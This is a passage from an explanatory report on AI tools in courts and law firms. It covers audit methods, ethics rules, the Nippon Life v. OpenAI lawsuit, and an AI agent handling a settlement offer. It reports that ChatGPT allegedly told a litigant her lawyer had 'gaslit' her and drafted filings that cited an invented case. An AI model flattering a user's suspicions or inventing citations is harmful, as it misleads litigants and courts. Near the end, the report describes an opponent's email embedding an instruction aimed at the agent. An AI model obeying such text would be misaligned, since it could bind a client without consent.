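| Notice to parties | Required only if generative AI wrote the whole document |
| Testing | Quarterly evaluation, with no detailed criteria or results published |

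The L.A. County courts' pilot of an AI tool that helps judges write rulings does best on sources. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) quotes Klapper saying that judges can verify the output themselves. Disclosure is the pilot's weakest area, because a judge could avoid the duty to disclose the use of AI by rewriting one sentence of a draft.

One Los Angeles judge was alarmed when colleagues suggested that the tool could one day write tentative decisions on prisoners' claims of racial bias. The judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court told CalMatters that the contract permits this use but that it has not begun. Because these claims concern people's liberty, CEPEJ's guidelines would limit the tool to technical support.

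Klapper argues that a machine's bias, unlike a person's, can be tested. That is a good reason to publish the tests. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but by May 2026 it had published no results.

### An audit with planted errors

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 draft decisions for a court, and reviewers change nine of them. That override rate doesn't show how good the review is, so the court pays independent lawyers to recheck every draft. They find errors in 80 drafts.

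Even if all nine changes corrected an error, 71 errors remain. The reviewers caught at most 9 out of 80, or 11%.

Planting known errors in test files and counting how many the reviewers find is cheaper than rechecking 1,000 decisions. The court takes closed cases and inserts 50 errors, such as a wrong date, a precedent cited for the opposite of its holding, or a summary that omits the tenant's letter. It mixes these files with correct ones. The reviewers know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and no test file can lead to a real decision.

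The reviewers find 12 of the 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 24%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, roughly 14% to 37% by the standard Wilson method. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 19% to 30%. The method treats the errors as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if one careless reviewer missed most of them.

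Even if reviewers catch 37% of errors, they miss most of them, so the court should stop treating review as an adequate safeguard for this task. The table shows two ways the court could meet a target of no more than 20 wrong decisions in 1,000.

| | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8% | 24% | 61 |
| Better review | 8% | 75% | 20 |
| Better tool | 2.6% | 24% | 20 |

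The same reviewers would find it hard to triple their catch rate without more time. While the supplier works on the tool, the court could restrict it to search and chronologies, or have judges write the findings themselves. The court should also sort the missed errors by type. If reviewers found nearly all the wrong dates but none of the missing letters, a list of unused documents would help more than another training course. The court should then repeat the test with new files.

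It also needs a comparison with the decisions judges make without the tool. If judges working alone erred in 10% of cases, the present arrangement would be an improvement, though still worse than the court's target.

The live catch rate was at most 11%, compared with 24% in the test. The difference may be chance, real errors may be harder to see than planted ones, or reviewers may work more carefully when they expect a test. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who follow advice more readily the more often they see it. If real judges behave this way, a pilot that shows recommendations in only a few cases will underestimate how much judges rely on them once every case has one. Courts should therefore repeat the audit after a full launch.

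*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where courts can test the most advanced AI models.

### Does the extra work cancel the time saved?

Courts buy these tools to save time, but most of the features above reduce the time saved. If a judge has to read the file, form a view, check the sources and write a statement, the tool may seem pointless.

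Some of the time saved remains because it comes from work that needs few safeguards. Rodriguez told Wu that his clerks would spend 30 minutes to an hour on a chronology that the software produces instantly. A judge still has to check the chronology for omissions, but that is faster than compiling it.

Drafting can save time too. Nevada hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Suppose instead that the referee spends 30 minutes on the transcript, five on forming a first view, ten on the sources and five on the statement of adoption. These invented figures total 50 minutes, which would still save more than two hours. The referee needs the extra 45 minutes to decide the case, so an office that can't spare them can't claim that a referee is deciding.

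Article 14 makes the safeguards proportionate to risk. An undisputed claim for a small sum could therefore need only a source check and an occasional audit, while a child custody case would need every safeguard, and if any were missing, the tool should make no recommendation.

The objection about accuracy is harder to answer. If a tool is better than its reviewers at a task, a design that encourages them to disagree with it could make the results worse. Posner and Saran found no logical errors in GPT-5's legal reasons, and it followed the law far more consistently than the judges did. An audit can detect whether reviewers are making results worse by counting how many of their changes corrected a draft and how many introduced errors.

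If officials who review software's drafts of routine decisions introduce more errors than they fix, the legislature could authorise the software to decide alone, with an easy right to object as in the German payment order. This would be more honest than paying officials just to sign the drafts. A court can't do the same with a contested judgment that the constitution reserves for a judge, but it could have the judge decide first and then use the software to look for mistakes. The judge would then benefit from the software's accuracy without starting from its answer.

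## Designing AI tools for lawyers

Lawyers advise their clients but can't order them to do anything, so a lawyer's memo never becomes binding the way a judge's draft does once the judge signs it. When an AI tool makes a recommendation to a lawyer, both the lawyer and the client can reject it. But lawyers also act in their clients' names when they file papers, serve notices and accept offers, and an email the client never saw may bind the client.

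The American Bar Association publishes model rules that US states adapt into binding ones. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a July meeting on lawyers' ethics reprints some of them. Under Rule 1.2(a), the client decides the aims of the case and whether to settle it, and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue those aims. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain enough for the client to make these decisions.

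A court's tool should set out both sides' arguments, but a lawyer's tool may write a one-sided brief because the opponent will answer it. When a tenant in a rent dispute asks her lawyer whether to fight or pay, however, the tool should weigh both sides. A lawyer who asks the model "Why will we win?" may get an argument for the client's side and pass it on to her as a forecast, so lawyers should word requests for advice as neutrally as judges should word their questions.

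### Duties that stay with the lawyer

In the United States, the usual starting point is the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) summarises it. Lawyers must understand what a tool does and how its output may fail, though they needn't become engineers. Filing AI-generated work without independently checking it can breach the duties of competence and of candour to the court. The Alabama bar tells lawyers to review an AI draft as they would a first-year associate's, checking the reasoning as well as the spelling, and to supervise the tool as they would a non-lawyer assistant.

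Courts have become less patient with lawyers who don't check AI output. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), lawyers defending Alabama's former prison commissioner filed motions with citations that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had added the citations without checking them, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions hadn't checked them either. The federal judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar, because fines had not stopped other lawyers from doing the same.

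In late 2025, a committee of the New York State Unified Court System proposed a model rule under which anyone signing a court paper would certify that they had reviewed it and that it contained nothing fabricated. The committee saw no need for lawyers who had done that review to disclose their use of AI. In May 2026, the Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) raised the question of whether a lawyer must also look for an opponent's AI errors and report them to the court.

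Invented cases are the easiest errors to find, since anyone can look a case up. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires lawyers to catch them, and also to keep control of strategy and supervise a system more closely the more it does by itself. These requirements matter most for agents, which plan and carry out several steps without a prompt for each. The guidance bars lawyers from letting an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own, or send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

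Billing rules affect how carefully lawyers review AI drafts. If a tool takes ten minutes to draft a brief that would have taken a lawyer four hours, the Alabama State Bar allows the lawyer to bill for the time spent reviewing it but not for the four hours. Lawyers paid by the hour therefore lose nothing by reviewing carefully, but those on a fixed fee earn more per hour by reviewing less. A firm that moves to fixed fees because of AI should therefore check its lawyers' reviews more closely.

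In Italy, Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025 allows lawyers and other members of the intellectual professions to use AI only for instrumental and supporting work, and requires their own intellectual work to predominate. They must also tell clients, in clear and simple language, which AI systems they use. American guidance mostly leaves that disclosure to the lawyer's judgement.

Article 13 includes no way to measure whether human work prevails. Suppose a model writes a twenty-page brief in a minute and the lawyer spends two hours correcting it. The lawyer's work prevails if measured by time, but the model wrote most of the words. A better test would be whether the lawyer chose the arguments and could defend each of them without the tool. The article sets no penalty of its own, so its effect will depend mainly on professional discipline and on claims by dissatisfied clients.

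### Why the EU treats lawyers' tools differently

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI tools for lawyers fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for justice because lawyers don't act on a court's behalf. The exclusion covers even tools that help lawyers prepare documents for a court, and the Commission treats experts hired by one of the parties the same way. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

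The objection is that judges mostly see what the parties give them. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of US filings by people without a lawyer. AI detectors make mistakes, so the figure is rough, but the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

A lawyer's error can end up in a court's order, because in American courts the winning side's lawyer often drafts the order for the judge to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the husband's lawyer in a Georgia divorce case prepared an order that relied on cases that don't exist, and the judge signed it. The appeals court set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. It thought the lawyer's filings had probably been drafted with generative AI. If the judge had used a program to write the same order, the EU would class that program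 as high-risk.

The Commission accepts a similar risk by leaving plain AI transcription outside the high-risk category, even though it acknowledges that a transcript error could affect somebody's fundamental rights. The case for leaving out lawyers' tools is stronger, because the opponent can answer a bad argument and the lawyer can lose their licence for an invented one. But this reasoning works when both sides have lawyers. A tenant without one is unlikely to notice that the landlord's brief misstates a precedent, so the judge has to check it. Courts could check every filing with ordinary citation-checking software, which would not require treating every lawyer's drafting tool as high-risk.

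### Legal information and legal advice

Software that serves the public directly has no lawyer to review its answers. Whether it may do this also depends on whether it gives legal information or legal advice. "A tenant may pay less rent while the heating is broken" is information, because it describes the law for everyone. Telling a tenant to pay 420 euros this month applies the law to that person's facts, which makes it advice, and in many places only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice as a service.

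American restrictions on who may practise law are more recent than they seem. Kalish notes that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the same right. Illinois, however, already required a licence, and in 1841 its Supreme Court said this protected litigants from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders".

In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a contract generator called Smartlaw did not provide a legal service. Users answered a series of questions, and the program assembled a contract from standard clauses. Like a book of forms, it covered typical situations and didn't examine the user's individual case. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a chatbot that reads a tenant's letters and tells her whether to pay, because its advice is based on her particular situation.

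Some tools are designed to stick to legal information rather than advice. The Alaska courts' virtual assistant bases its answers on official self-help guides and links to its sources, according to the New York State Unified Court System. A law firm's website chatbot is riskier. The Alabama State Bar warns that if the chatbot gives specific advice without stating that it isn't a lawyer, and no lawyer reviews its answers, this may be unauthorised practice, for which the firm's lawyer could be responsible. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon's bar has allowed AI agents to interview prospective clients, subject to conditions.

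Letting chatbots give legal information but not advice can also leave people without the help they need. People who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to ask a chatbot about an eviction, and a general description of the law may not help them decide what to do in the few days they have.

### Suing the maker of a chatbot

In a complaint filed in March, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) asked a federal court in Chicago whether a chatbot's maker practises law. The complaint describes Nippon's dispute with Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, gave up all related claims, known or unknown, and had her lawsuit dismissed with prejudice, which means she couldn't bring it again. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she couldn't.

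According to Kalish, Nippon alleges that she then uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. One filing cited an invented case. Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence.

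In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice but lacks the knowledge and intent needed to interfere with a contract. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its product. The case was still pending in October.

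OpenAI's argument about intent is relevant to the claims of interference and abuse. It is less convincing on unauthorised practice, because Illinois courts define practising law by what someone does, such as preparing court papers or advising clients. Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law.

Nippon's case also has weaknesses. It relies on a statute written for unlicensed individuals, and Nippon didn't plead the 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services. The licensing rules were meant to protect the person who receives bad advice, but Nippon was that person's opponent.

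A New York bill, S7263, would let users sue whoever runs a chatbot for damage caused by a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave it, StateScoop reports. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defence, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Companies that only license the underlying model to others would be exempt. The bill has been with the Senate's Rules Committee since 5 June 2026, LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows.

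Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends. The criticism is fair because the bill lists "information" among the things that can create liability. A cautious company might therefore stop its chatbot from even explaining how to answer an eviction notice.

### Acts that are hard to take back

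Most of what a legal agent does is easy to correct. The Alabama State Bar gives the example of an agent that notices a new file, drafts a response, emails it to the client and enters the deadline in the calendar. A lawyer can fix a wrong calendar entry if someone catches it in time. Other acts change the client's legal position as soon as they reach the court or the other side.

| Act | Why it is hard to undo | Who should confirm it |
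|---|---|---|
| Filing a court paper | Withdrawing it may not prevent costs or sanctions | The lawyer, and the client too if it gives up a claim |
| Serving notice, for example to end a lease | It generally takes effect on arrival | The lawyer, on the client's instructions |
| Accepting an offer | It creates a contract that the other side can enforce | The client decides, and the lawyer confirms the text |
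| Waiving a right | The other side may refuse to give it back | The client decides after an explanation, and the lawyer confirms the text |

An ordinary email can create a binding settlement. In 2021 a New York appeals court enforced a $400,000 settlement that lawyers had agreed by email, although it later emerged that an arbitrator had awarded the injured person $975,000. The court held that it made no difference whether the lawyer had typed his name or his email program had added it.

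A firm whose AI agent sent an acceptance by mistake would probably lose if it argued that nobody had decided to accept, even though the Australian tax office won with a similar argument about the letter its officer hadn't read. In contract cases, courts generally consider what the recipient could reasonably understand. In Germany, a lawyer's authority to conduct a lawsuit normally includes authority to settle it, and a client who has limited that authority can rely on the limit only if the opponent knew about it.

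### An agent that could send the reply

Suppose the tenant in the rent case has moved out and is waiting for her deposit of 1,200 euros. The landlord's lawyer emails an offer to settle "all claims arising from the tenancy" if the tenant pays 1,100 euros instead of 1,800. The offer expires in seven days. Her lawyer's AI agent has access to the file and the firm's email.

The agent can read the offer, enter the deadline and estimate the likely result without asking anyone. It estimates a 50% chance that the court will accept her account of the heating. If the court does, a 30% reduction would leave her owing 1,260 euros. If not, she would owe the full 1,800. Leaving legal costs aside, she would owe 1,530 euros on average, so the offer seems to save her 430. The agent drafts a one-line acceptance.

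The draft does not account for the deposit. Read literally, the settlement would include it, so if she would otherwise have got all of it back, accepting would leave her 770 euros worse off. A good model might well detect this, but somebody would have to ask her to find out that she would rather pay in instalments, or that she wants a court to confirm she was right about the heating.

The lawyer should therefore review the analysis before the client sees it, checking the clause against the file and comparing the 50% estimate with their own. The lawyer then explains the choices to the tenant, and she decides. The firm should record her instruction by stating what she will pay, what she will give up and by when, because "yes, go ahead" could refer to an earlier draft. Suppose she agrees to pay 1,100 euros on the condition that she keeps her claim to the deposit.

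In German law, accepting an offer with changes counts as rejecting it and making a new one. The landlord could then refuse the new offer, and the client could no longer accept the original terms. Her lawyer has to warn her of this before she decides. A counter-offer therefore needs the same two confirmations as an acceptance, and a tool that asked for confirmation only before the word "accept" would miss it.

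The lawyer gives the last confirmation just before sending, after seeing the exact text, the recipient and the instruction the message carries out. The agent should be unable to send the message without that approval, which should lapse if anyone edits the text or the landlord sends another message. This fits the Alabama bar's advice to require a documented human review before an agent acts, and never to delegate negotiation to AI. The bar also reprints a proposed rule that legal agents should take prompts only from the attorney. In a negotiation, the opponent writes much of what the agent reads, so the agent must treat a sentence such as "reply to confirm acceptance" as part of the offer, not as an instruction.

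The tenant could shorten the process by authorising her lawyer in advance to accept anything up to 1,200 euros that does not affect the deposit. The lawyer would then not need to consult her again, but should still read the reply before it is sent.

Because of these checks, the client could lose a good offer if the lawyer is ill on the seventh day. The agent should warn the lawyer well before the deadline and then alert a named colleague, who can ask the landlord for more time. If nobody responds, the agent should send the landlord nothing. The client would lose the offer but could still defend the claim in court, whereas she might lose both the defence and the deposit if the agent mistakenly accepted.

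If an unapproved reply goes out, the lawyer should contact the other side immediately and tell the client. The ABA advised in 2018 that lawyers must inform current clients of material errors, and a 2026 proposal reprinted by the Colorado Supreme Court would add this to the comments on Rule 1.4. Wanting to avoid embarrassment or a damages claim would not excuse the lawyer's silence.
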